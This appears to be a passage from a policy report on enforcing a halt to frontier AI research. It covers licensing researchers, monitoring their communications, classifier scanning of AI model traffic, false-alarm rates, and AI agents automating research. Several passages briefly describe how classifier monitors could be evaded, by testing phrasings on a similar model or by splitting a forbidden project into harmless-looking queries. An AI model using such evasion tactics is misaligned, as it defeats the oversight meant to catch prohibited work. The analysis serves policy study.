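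These controls are meant to keep valuable technology in China, not to slow its development. Officials became more worried after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, for $2 billion. The Chinese government later forced Meta to undo the deal. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reports Bloomberg's view that ambitious researchers may now have to choose early in their careers between staying in China and leaving for good.

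A halt would give governments a reason to keep such controls, since a researcher could move to a country outside the agreement and continue there. The controls would also affect people who had already stopped the forbidden work, because they would still know how to do it. Their families would be burdened too, despite having done no research.

### Where to draw the line

The number of people who need a licence matters more than almost any other choice. The table uses the earlier estimates for company technical staff and conference attendees, and 30 million as a proxy for the number of people with basic technical knowledge. It assumes that each person is checked every three years and that checks are refused at the pathogen programme's rate of 500 in 88,536.

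| People who need a licence | Checks per year | Refusals in one full round of checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,700 | 28 |
| 70,000 | 23,000 | 400 |
| 30 million | 10 million | 170,000 |

Refusals could be much more common among AI researchers, because so many of them work outside their own countries and no laboratory would have screened them first.

Licensing 5,000 people would be a smaller task than running the pathogen programme. Nearly all of them work for large companies, which could nominate them and handle the paperwork. Licensing 70,000 would require the United States and other countries to vet many university researchers and students. The FBI has averaged about 4,200 pathogen checks a year, so a single agency doing all the vetting would have more than five times as much work.

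If 30 million people needed licences, officials would do more than a hundred times as many checks each year as the FBI unit has done in its history. They could hardly investigate anyone properly, and a licence would become close to a permit to program a computer. A government could avoid this by licensing an activity, such as experiments on training methods, instead of everyone with the relevant skills. But it would then need a way to find people who did that activity without a licence.

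### The student's application

A licensing requirement for company staff alone would not apply to the student in the test case, but one for conference-level researchers probably would. An unlicensed student would then break the law by running the first experiment, long before knowing whether the idea worked. This is harsh, but it gives clearer warning than a law that makes a result secret at the moment of discovery.

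If AI licensing copied the pathogen programme, a university would have to nominate each student, and a student who rented chips privately would have nobody to nominate them. A citizen of Iran without permanent residence could not qualify, and someone whose visa lapsed halfway through a doctorate would have to stop their research. The government could offer trainee licences to people who work under a licensed supervisor, since otherwise nobody could learn the field legally. Supervisors would then risk losing their own licences over a student's mistakes, and might take fewer students.

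A licence would not allow the student to develop a prohibited method. Because of the licence, officials would know who the student was and the student would have a strong reason to report the result, but the student could still explain it to friends.

Licensing is easier to enforce for pathogen research, because a laboratory can lock its freezer and a supplier can ask for proof of approval. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to make cloud companies check for a licence before they rent out chips. But people also use sets of eight chips for medical imaging, weather forecasting and many other things. Either all these customers would need licences, or the companies would have to rely on what customers said they were doing. An unlicensed researcher could also avoid this check by using chips that someone already owned.

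Small mistakes can have serious consequences under such a system. Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, kept anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. He faced prison and large fines, and ended up with a record that could rule out a military career, according to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*. An AI researcher could make a similar mistake by leaving old training code on a laptop after a licence expired.

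### Accountability and exclusion

Licensing would do most to restrain people inside companies. A rich company might tolerate a fine for breaking the halt, but an engineer who could lose their career would have a personal reason to refuse an illegal order. Sharma makes a similar argument for giving engineers professional duties that their employers cannot override. Inspectors would also know whom to interview if a model suddenly became more capable. Licensing would not restrain a secret state project, because the government running it would also issue the licences.

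The threat of losing a licence works because a researcher who loses one could be shut out of the field in every country that joined the agreement. By contrast, someone who loses a security clearance, as Robert Oppenheimer did in 1954, may still find work that doesn't require one. Officials could also withdraw a licence with much less evidence than they would need to convict the researcher of a crime, and the researcher would earn nothing from research while appealing.

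Independent critics would be especially vulnerable to licensing restrictions. The public relies on researchers outside the companies to test whether AI models are safe, and some of that testing requires the same skills and experiments as controlled research. If only employers could nominate people for licences, an engineer who resigned in protest would lose access to the work needed to support their complaint. Letting people apply without an employer would help, but they would lack the daily supervision that the pathogen programme relies on laboratories to provide.

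## What would monitoring researchers' communications involve?

Officials who license researchers still have to find out what licensees are working on and whether anyone is doing the same work without a licence. They could do this by examining people's code, devices and messages. Most of the methods Scher lists would apply to high-risk researchers, meaning people whose legal work is close to forbidden research or who have the skills and equipment to do it. The methods vary widely in how much they reveal about people who have done nothing wrong.

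### From work code to private messages

Automated code review is the least intrusive option. Scher suggests that an AI system could read all the code, experiment logs and research documents at high-risk organisations. It would pass on only findings relevant to compliance, such as a new training algorithm, so human inspectors would not see the organisation's other secrets. The records would show what each engineer builds, and probably when they work and how much they get done, but little about their life outside work. Inspectors would have to make sure that the organisation submitted everything and that nobody could trick the AI system.

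Many companies already use monitoring software on work devices to log which programs employees use and to block confidential files from leaving the network. Scher's proposal would add outside inspectors to oversee this software. People also use work laptops to book medical appointments, argue with a spouse or look for another job, and the software could record all of that. With automatic analysis, nobody would read most of this data, but somebody would still hold it.

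Employees can get around such software. According to prosecutors, a Google engineer copied confidential material about the company's AI systems into a note-taking program on a work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. The engineer also had a colleague scan an office badge to hide a trip to China. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, a judge in August 2026 upheld the engineer's conviction for stealing trade secrets but threw out the espionage charges for lack of proof that the engineer had colluded with the Chinese government.

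Interviews can reveal opinions, intentions and friendships that files don't contain. Inspectors would ask high-risk researchers whether they had done forbidden work since the rules began, perhaps with an official from the researcher's own country overseeing the conversation. The researcher at least knows the questions and can choose how to answer. A polygraph takes away some of that control, because it records breathing, pulse and sweating, which an examiner checks for changes that might indicate a lie. The CIA and the NSA require their staff to take polygraphs, although scientists have not shown that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even an unreliable result could prompt further investigation, which would be hard on honest people who get nervous.

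A government could also make high-risk researchers work in secured rooms without their phones, as people who handle classified material often do. Inspectors would also check badge records and network logs. Monitoring a secured room would reveal less about a person than monitoring a laptop, since researchers would do little private business there. But working in secured rooms would restrict behaviour much more. For example, a parent whose child fell ill might not hear about it for hours.

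Intercepting private messages reveals the most. Scher suggests that intelligence agencies could intercept the communications of high-risk people, question those close to them, and search financial records for chip rentals. Private messages can reveal someone's health, politics, religion and love life, and intercepting them also exposes everyone who writes to that person. Even a record of who contacted whom can identify a journalist's source. A researcher can leave a monitored laptop at the office, but has no similar way to escape interception.

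Scher warns of the risk of political repression, but he also expects intelligence gathering to be among the best ways to find secret projects. Governments would therefore be reluctant to give up the most intrusive option.

### Most alarms would be false

Suppose a government monitors the roughly 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences, and 70 of them are breaking the rules. Its detector catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The detector would flag 63 of the 70 violators and about 699 of the 69,930 innocent people, so only about 8% of the 762 people flagged would be guilty.

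The detector in this example is good, but violators are so rare that even its small error rate among innocent people produces more false alarms than there are real violations. The problem gets worse as the monitored group grows, as the table shows for the same detector and the same 70 violators.

| People monitored | Violators caught | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are guilty |
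|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 63 | 49 | 56% |
| 70,000 | 63 | 699 | 8% |
| 30 million | 63 | 300,000 | 0.02% |

The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, made a similar calculation for polygraphs in 2003. It imagined an agency with 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees.

A second check would help a lot if its errors were independent of the first check's. With the same error rates, it would leave 57 violators and only seven innocent people under suspicion. But two checks often make the same mistake. If a message about efficient training for X-ray software looks suspicious to one reader, it may well look suspicious to the next.

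The harm to innocent people depends on how officials respond to an alarm. A ten-minute look at some code would do little harm, but a search of someone's home could do a lot. If each alarm took one investigator two weeks, the 762 alarms in the example would occupy about 32 investigators for a year.

### What changes when AI can read everything

Until recently, most private messages were safe from monitoring because governments had too few people to read them. If each of the 70,000 researchers sent 10,000 messages a year and a person needed 20 seconds to read each one, the government would need about 1,900 full-time readers. If an AI model cost a dollar per million words read, reading the same messages, at 100 words each, would cost about $70,000. At that price, officials would have little financial reason to monitor only people they already suspected.

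The US Defense Department plans to have computers screen the academics it funds for links to foreign adversaries, after an internal watchdog found that it had only two people to check 27,000 research awards (Sternstein, 2026, *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*). David Cattler, who led the agency that vets people for security clearances until September 2025, told Sternstein that such tools are useful for finding patterns but that human analysts must judge context and intent. This screening looks at affiliations and funding rather than private messages, but officials monitoring messages would also be tempted to accept the computer's answer if they had too few people to check it.

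AI should make fewer mistakes than older systems that searched for keywords, because it can tell a joke from a plan and often one technical method from another. But even a low error rate would produce many false alarms over a year. If a model wrongly flags one innocent message in 100,000, someone who sends 10,000 messages a year has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Among 70,000 such researchers, that would be about 6,700 innocent people a year. Many agencies might also use the same model, so a person whose writing style it tended to misclassify could come under suspicion repeatedly. A careful violator could test phrases on a similar model to find wording that wouldn't be flagged.

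### Xiaoxing Xi's emails

A misread message can lead to a scientist's arrest, as it did for Xiaoxing Xi, a naturalised American born in China who chaired the physics department at Temple University in Philadelphia. Early on 21 May 2015, FBI agents with guns and a battering ram came to his house, handcuffed him and held his wife and daughters at gunpoint. Prosecutors charged him with four counts of wire fraud over four emails he had sent to colleagues in China.

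Prosecutors thought the emails disclosed the design of a pocket heater, a device for making thin superconducting films. Xi had leased one and promised not to share the technology. The emails were about a different process, which he had invented and published. The pocket heater's design had also been public since a conference in 2003.

Xi's lawyers sent the emails to leading experts and to one of the heater's inventors, who confirmed that the emails had nothing to do with the heater. The government dropped the case in September 2015. In a later lawsuit, Xi alleged that the inventor had already told the FBI's lead agent the same thing, and that the agent told prosecutors the opposite. An appeals court let part of the lawsuit go ahead in *Xi v. Haugen* (Krause, 2023). At that stage the court had to assume that Xi's account was true, so it did not decide whether it was.

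Temple had put Xi on leave and removed him as chair. He had to pay heavy legal fees and lost access to his laboratory, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Dismisses Claims in Chinese American Professor’s Lawsuit*. Xi told Physics Today in its *Q&A* (2025) that he had faced up to 80 years in prison. He had nine grants and ten students when the FBI arrested him, and ten years later he had two grants and no students. His family still worries that the FBI could twist anything they say on the phone or write.

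A capable AI system reading the emails might have noticed that they described a different device, so better technology could prevent some such errors. It would not help if an investigator ignored the correct answer, as Xi alleges one did. Permitted and forbidden AI research would often be harder to tell apart than the two heaters were.

### The China Initiative

Three years after Xi's arrest, the Justice Department set up the China Initiative to counter Chinese spying and theft of technology. It charged about two dozen academic scientists, most of them of Chinese origin, according to *When the geopolitical threat of China stokes bias against Asian Americans*. Many were accused of failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding, not of passing on secrets. Prosecutors accused Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, of hiding such links, but dropped the charges in January 2022. The department ended the programme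 the next month.

In late 2021, MIT Technology Review counted 148 people charged under the China Initiative. Nearly 90% were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter had been convicted. Some cases were unfinished and many defendants lived outside the United States, so the low conviction rate does not show that the rest were innocent. Sternstein writes that prosecutors dropped nearly all the fraud charges against ethnic Chinese scientists. This seems too strong, because several academics pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial, but the record is still poor for a programme meant to catch spies.

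*Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study of cases under the Economic Espionage Act, found statistical differences suggesting that the government prosecutes innocent Asian defendants far more often than others. The study could not rule out that people of Chinese descent had also committed more espionage in recent years. Defendants who were not convicted of espionage may still have committed it.

For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities in late 2021 and early 2022. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions reports that 61% had thought about leaving the country and 45% were avoiding applying for federal grants. The researchers acknowledged in their 2022 preprint that the sample may exaggerate the fear. They ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, which campaigns on this issue,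 and frightened scientists may have been more likely to reply.

The researchers also used the addresses on published papers to track where people worked. Departures of China-born scientists rose by 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left moved to China. The initiative cannot account for all of the increase, because departures had already been growing, and the pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities probably contributed.

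NIH investigations had a similar effect. Scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues published less in the life sciences afterwards, and their papers had less impact, according to *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study said the investigations had damaged their research. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years. Nearly all were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions, which would include legal projects.

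Investigations have since increased again. In June 2026, Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor who now defends researchers, described a "large uptick", with searches of people's homes and questioning at the border. Seth (2026) reports in *China Initiative 2.0* that most of these investigations had not led to charges. Fisher sees only the people who need a lawyer, so we can't tell from his account how common such investigations are. People who are never charged may still spend months under suspicion.

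The China Initiative relied heavily on grant forms and university records, and did not involve reading everyone's messages. A halt that added routine interception would give investigators far more material to misinterpret.

### What people stop reading and writing

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's documents about NSA surveillance of the internet, which let researchers study how ordinary people behave once they know the government may be watching. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found a sudden, statistically significant fall in traffic to sensitive Wikipedia articles. According to Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real*, the study used 48 topics that the Department of Homeland Security tracks on social media, such as al-Qaeda and dirty bombs.

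Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports an immediate fall of about 30%, or 20% without the article on Hamas, which had unusual traffic. The fall was larger for the subjects that survey respondents had rated as most private, according to a 2016 summary by Citizen Lab, the research institute where Penney was a fellow. This supports the idea that fear caused the fall.

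Still, Wikipedia's overall traffic may have been declining at the same time. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look bigger. Penney measured page visits, so he could not tell whether the missing readers gave up on the subject or read about it elsewhere.

Google searches changed much less. The economist Catherine Tucker found that American searches for terms that might worry the government fell by about 5%, as she explains in Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. The statistics blog StatsChat (2014) points out that searches in other categories fell similarly, so fear of the government may not explain the whole change.

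PEN America, a writers' association, surveyed just over 500 American writers in October 2013, and about one in six said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. The writers who responded were probably more worried about surveillance than most, and people do not always describe their own behaviour accurately.

There is fairly good evidence that monitoring has some chilling effect, though its size is uncertain. AI researchers might react more strongly than Wikipedia readers did, because they would know the monitoring was aimed at their profession and that a mistake could lead to prison. They would probably avoid some permitted work, and might stop asking colleagues questions that would help them find errors.

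### Cameras on everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme version of monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing their colour. Most inventions are beneficial or have mixed effects, but a black ball is one that would destroy civilisation by default. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials, a few malicious people could destroy every major city. Governments could prevent this only by stopping nearly every attempt before it succeeded.

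Bostrom then imagines that everyone must wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software analyzes the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, an official watches the feed and decides whether to question the wearer or send the police. He calculated that the system would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. He chose the sinister name on purpose and did not recommend building the system now. He argued that in a world with such a weapon, people might have to choose between this kind of surveillance and disaster.

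Many critics think the surveillance itself could be the disaster, since whoever ran it could stop any opposition before it formed. Bostrom accepts that danger, and they disagree largely about whether a black ball, an invention that destroys civilisation, is more likely than a lasting tyranny. History has many examples of tyranny but none so far of such an invention. Waiting for clear evidence of a black ball before building the system would be safer, but Bostrom worries that a government might then have no time. He considers having the system ready without switching it on, though that would create a great temptation to use it.

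The tags might not work very well either. If the software wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 each day, it would raise about 800,000 false alarms daily worldwide. The tags would also be poorly suited to AI research, because someone inventing a training method, unlike someone assembling a bomb, looks on camera like anyone else typing at a desk. And the student's method is far less dangerous than the threat Bostrom uses to justify the tags.

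### Monitoring AI systems instead

If AI systems come to do most AI research, governments could monitor those systems and fewer human researchers. Scher suggests running classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on all inputs and outputs of AI models on monitored chips to look for signs of forbidden research. Many AI companies already scan conversations for other banned uses, such as help with biological weapons. Scanning code that one AI agent sends to another inside a company doesn't intrude on anyone's private life, and the company could stop the agents' work immediately.

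Members of the public ask chatbots about symptoms, debts, divorces and legal trouble, and they paste in letters from friends without their permission. A classifier would have to scan all of this to find the rare user working on a training method. Companies can often see these conversations already, but a government requirement would turn the enforcement of a company's own rules into a search for crimes. For users, that would be close to having their private messages intercepted.

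Other checks would reveal less than monitoring researchers' communications. Inspectors could review the code for large training runs, which would expose developers but not the millions of people who later use the model. They could also test new models for unexplained improvements. Cloud companies could measure how much power and memory a job uses without reading its contents, although a forbidden experiment may look much like a legal one. Scher also considers letting chips run only approved models. This would not require reading users' conversations, but users would lose the freedom to build or modify a model themselves.

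All these checks depend on knowing where the chips are. Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable", and a capable open model can run on hardware that small. A user could also hide a forbidden project by splitting it into harmless-looking questions. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to notice most large projects, but accept that a few people with ordinary hardware might escape attention. Automated checks inside AI companies and on large training runs seem to offer the most information with the least intrusion. Reading everyone's chatbot conversations to catch the remaining few would invade privacy far more, with a less certain benefit.

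### The student's messages

Monitoring at the leading AI companies would miss the student in the test case. A university could put monitoring software on the student's work laptop, but the student could use a personal one. The cloud company would probably see nothing unusual in eight busy chips.

If the student used a commercial AI model to write code, a classifier might recognise the forbidden method during the experiments. Messages to the supervisor and friends would come later, so intercepting them could only limit how far the idea spread. Many messaging services encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. To get around this, an agency would have to put software on the sender's or recipient's phone, obtain a copy from a recipient or make the service weaken its encryption for everyone.

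Suppose the agency reads a message in which the student says a small change has halved the cost of training. Students often send messages like this about improvements that turn out not to work. At the error rates in the example above, a flagged person would have an 8% chance of being guilty. To learn more, investigators would probably read the student's other messages and those of the supervisor and friends, who may have done nothing except listen. If the student had worked without an AI assistant and described the method over coffee, investigators would have no message to find.

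## How much would these measures slow AI progress?

No combination of the four instruments would catch everyone like the student in the test case. A halt could still slow algorithmic progress considerably if most researchers gave up the forbidden work and the few who continued could make little progress with small computers. There is some evidence on both points, but most of it comes from years when nobody was trying to stop the research.

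### What people can discover with a few chips

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much hardware it takes to develop new methods. It covers 36 improvements to pre-training that went into Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each one, it estimates the total operations in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware used. The inventors of the transformer, for example, trained their models on one machine with eight chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. All the experiments in their paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which eight H100s could do in under two hours by the draft agreement's figures.

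A limit of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 improvements, and a limit on total operations at the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would also have ruled out only about half. Barnett concludes that limits on computation alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would probably need legal restrictions as well.

The research took more computing power than these figures show, because papers seldom report failed experiments and often leave large-scale testing to others. Barnett also had no data on the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, or on the later phases of training. But researchers with less hardware would probably waste less of it.

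New ideas are also getting more expensive to test, because the number of operations used in the experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips got cheaper. If the trends continue, a typical improvement in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s, which would cost about $31 million at the draft agreement's price. Eight chips would then be enough for a much smaller share of new methods than in the past.

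Small experiments look even less useful in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a study from MIT. The team removed known improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements had cut computation by less than half. The team also compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for processing language. The transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a low level of performance and 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. That figure is uncertain, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and leading models have hundreds of billions. But an advantage that grows this much with scale would explain why a method's value can be hard to see on small machines.

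Researchers have misjudged methods before because they tested them at small scale. In 2020 a team at OpenAI published a rule for dividing computation between a bigger model and more training data. The rule gave too little weight to data, partly because the experiments were small, and a team at DeepMind corrected it two years later. Epoch AI gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mostly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its benefits became obvious only when models grew.

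The two studies are more compatible than they first seem. The transformer took little compute to invent, but most of its value appeared later, on much larger computers. A hidden group with eight chips might therefore make a similar discovery, but it would struggle to recognise its importance and could not exploit it. Nor could the group use a large monitored cluster without risking detection, because under Scher's proposal inspectors would check the code for every big training run for unfamiliar methods.

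Such a group would be more likely to succeed with modest improvements that work at any scale. A quarter of Barnett's 36 improvements took almost no training computation to develop. Some were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so researchers could check that the results were as good without training a whole model, although a few needed dozens of chips for a short test. Barnett suggests that strict limits on computation might push researchers towards ideas that suit small computers, which are the ideas a halt would most need to stop.

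### If most of the research stopped

Scher expects that making the research a crime would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Scher reasons that most people and companies obey the law, that the work would carry a stigma, and that investors would take their money elsewhere. Scher calls the estimate informal and speculative, and says it depends on whether people believe the government will enforce the law. The estimate comes from an organisation that wants a halt, and no country has tried anything similar with AI.

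Suppose that without such a cut, algorithms would have become three times as efficient every year for 20 years, a total gain of about 3.5 billion-fold. Let r be the share of research effort that remains after the cut. If the rate of progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, is proportional to effort, the total gain is 3^(20r). If the rate is proportional to the square root of effort, the gain is 3^(20√r).

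| Effort that remains | 20-year gain if progress is proportional to effort | 20-year gain if progress follows the square root of effort |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 billion-fold | 3.5 billion-fold |
| 10% | 9-fold | about 1,000-fold |
| 1% | 1.2-fold | 9-fold |

Threefold yearly gains would close the gap between the draft agreement's two thresholds in about 4.2 years. Closing it would take about 13 years in the thousandfold case and about 42 in the ninefold cases. So at 10% effort, the halt could have either one decade or four before the gap closes, depending on a formula that nobody has tested under these conditions.

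A simple economic model in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, helps explain the difference. In this model, researchers' labour and computation for experiments are equally important. If labour falls to 10% and computation stays the same, progress falls to about 32%, the square root of 10%. If both fall to 10%, progress falls to 10%. The thousandfold gain therefore applies to a halt that removes nine in ten researchers but leaves all the chips. If the halt also removes nine-tenths of the experimental hardware, the gain is ninefold. However, Cotra's model describes a growing laboratory and might not hold for a collapse on this scale.

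The illustration also assumes that effort drops immediately and never recovers, that those who continue are as productive as those who stop, and that nobody makes a sudden breakthrough. The threefold starting rate is uncertain too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the training needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

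Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that improvements stay equally easy to find. Cunningham and colleagues point out that traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, have needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. If each doubling of efficiency made the next one twice as hard, the thousandfold gain in the table would shrink to about eightfold. Cheaper hardware, however, would speed progress up. If the computation a given sum can buy grew 1.3-fold a year, it would be about 190 times as great after 20 years, even if nobody improved an algorithm. The controls on chip design and manufacture might then matter more than the rules for AI researchers.

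### When AI systems do the research

These calculations assume that people do the research, which is becoming less true. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the harder coding tasks for running finished models. OpenAI still describes humans as central to the work.

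Evidence of faster progress at Anthropic appeared the same month in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

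The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the acceleration ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and falls to 1.4-fold if METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

AI's role in the acceleration is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers work faster will buy more computation to test their ideas, and that this leaves AI responsible for less than half of the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated whether AI's help with research already produces a self-sustaining acceleration. That would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests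 of AI models, to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Their estimate is 9%, though it has been rising.

Even on cautious estimates, AI would weaken any rule that works by reducing the number of researchers. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, calculates that AI may need to make researchers around ten times as productive to double the overall pace of progress. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. If the tenfold figure is right, a tenth of the researchers with AI could supply as much labour as the whole workforce did without it. In that case, Scher's upper estimate of 10% would mean no reduction in labour from the level before AI began to help.

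A hidden group would still need chips. If it had eight H100s, it would have to divide them between running the AI researchers and running the experiments, and both can use as much computation as they are given. Until AI can do most of the research, a forbidden project needs experts as well as computation. Afterwards, as Scher puts it, "only compute is needed", though Scher assumes that the group also has a sufficiently capable model. Controlling chips and models would then achieve most of what licences and communications monitoring achieve while projects still need human experts.

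The four instruments all depend on someone who can apply for a licence, submit a paper, keep a secret or send a message. One licensed engineer could direct hundreds of AI agents, which could improve a training method without anyone writing a paper about it. The engineer might not understand the result well enough to know it was secret. Prison would not deter the agents. But a company could stop them by switching them off, which is much easier than changing the minds of hundreds of researchers.

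Scher suggests preventing developers from building models that can do AI research. An agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below some maximum on tests of research ability. But testers can't yet establish the most a model can do, so a low score would be weak evidence that it can't do research. An agreement could also restrict the spread of models that are already capable. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall all the copies. Scher doubts that company security would stop a well-resourced government from stealing unpublished weights.

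Scher and colleagues intended their agreement to take effect before AI could automate AI research. Judging by the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, that point seems close. Even a student with eight chips could now hand much of the coding to an agent, and might never need to discuss the idea with a supervisor or friends.

### Where the research could go

If a halt stopped research in one place, some of it would continue elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. They expect the next developer to catch up within a couple of years if both countries paused but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a response to a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, likewise objected that American rules would have no force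 abroad.

Catching up with today's best models is easier than surpassing them, and developers outside the leading American companies have much less hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese companies Minimax and Zhipu AI combined, and the shortage makes it harder for such companies to run experiments. They still invent new methods. DeepSeek's staff developed 5 of the 17 improvements that Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, although this count may overstate their share because developers tend to cite their own work more than other people's. Barnett expects American limits on chip exports to do little to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries.

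Knowledge also crosses borders more easily than chips do. If a laboratory outside the agreement published a cheaper training method, people in every member country could read it. Domestic rules would then have delayed the method only until the foreign laboratory found it.

A secret state project would be harder to slow than a foreign company. It could have experts, money and a hidden data centre, and its government would have no reason to prosecute anyone who worked on it. Scher considers undisclosed data centres the most difficult problem, because AI systems could do both the thinking and the experiments there. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers offer the best chance of finding one. Research rules at home would help only indirectly, by depriving the project of new public results to build on. It would then have to find more improvements and catch more mistakes itself, as the Manhattan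 Project did, but it might still succeed if it had enough chips and capable AI.

Companies could also do research in secret while continuing to operate openly. The draft agreement would let them keep running their existing models, so they would have a legitimate reason to study how to run them more cheaply. Some of what they learned might also make training cheaper, and they would not need to publish it. Anthropic already told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A halt that relied on prepublication review would therefore mostly restrain universities.

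### Whether enforcement has to catch everyone

Brookings predicted that violations of a moratorium would be "nearly impossible to detect" unless someone inside reported them. Supporters of a halt can mostly agree and still expect research restrictions to work. A company with thousands of employees cannot easily run a large illegal project, since any one of them might report it. Its lawyers, insurers and shareholders would object well before any inspection. If the company stopped, its researchers would lose both their chips and their salaries for this work. On this view, Scher's 1–10% figure depends much more on law-abiding people changing jobs than on officials catching those who continue.

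Money would become a bigger obstacle if experiments kept getting more expensive. Few people could raise $31 million for chips while hiding the purpose from banks, suppliers and investors. Stigma could also reduce the number of newcomers. Ambitious students choose fields with jobs and prestige, so fewer would spend years learning skills they could not put on a CV.

Secrecy would also make the remaining researchers less productive. Most improvements on Barnett's list built on earlier published work, and a hidden group could not ask outsiders for help or check its results against theirs. Publishing to win recognition or encourage others would give investigators evidence to follow. Publishing anonymously would reduce that risk but remove most of the career benefits.

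This reply is strongest for a halt meant to slow progress over many years. It is weaker if a single discovery could make dangerous AI possible on ordinary computers, because one person who ignored the law might be enough. The reply also depends on researchers accepting that the ban is justified. Academic cryptographers never saw their work as shameful, whatever the NSA thought of it, and their field grew for decades. If AI researchers felt the same way, the government would have to rely much more on detection and punishment, and Scher's estimate would probably be too optimistic.

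## Would these measures survive in court?

If a government punished people for forbidden research or stopped them from publishing it, some would sue. The United States has the richest case law on secret and dangerous science. Much of it concerns the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Judges apply that protection most strictly against prior restraints, which ban speech before it occurs.

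### Bans before publication

The modern rule comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A Minnesota court had closed a newspaper that accused local officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the state could punish libel after publication but could not ban future issues. It allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships in wartime.

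Forty years later the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The newspapers won 6–3 at the U.S. Supreme Court in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). The Court's very short joint opinion held that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against it, and that the government had not overcome it.

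All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices also wrote separate opinions. Justice Potter Stewart was sure that some of the documents should stay secret, but could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. This phrase became the usual test, although only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion. Justice William Brennan would have refused any ban based on "surmise or conjecture", but thought the government might be able to suppress information that would set off a nuclear holocaust. Justices Byron White and Thurgood Marshall stressed that Congress had not authorised such bans.

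### The hydrogen bomb article

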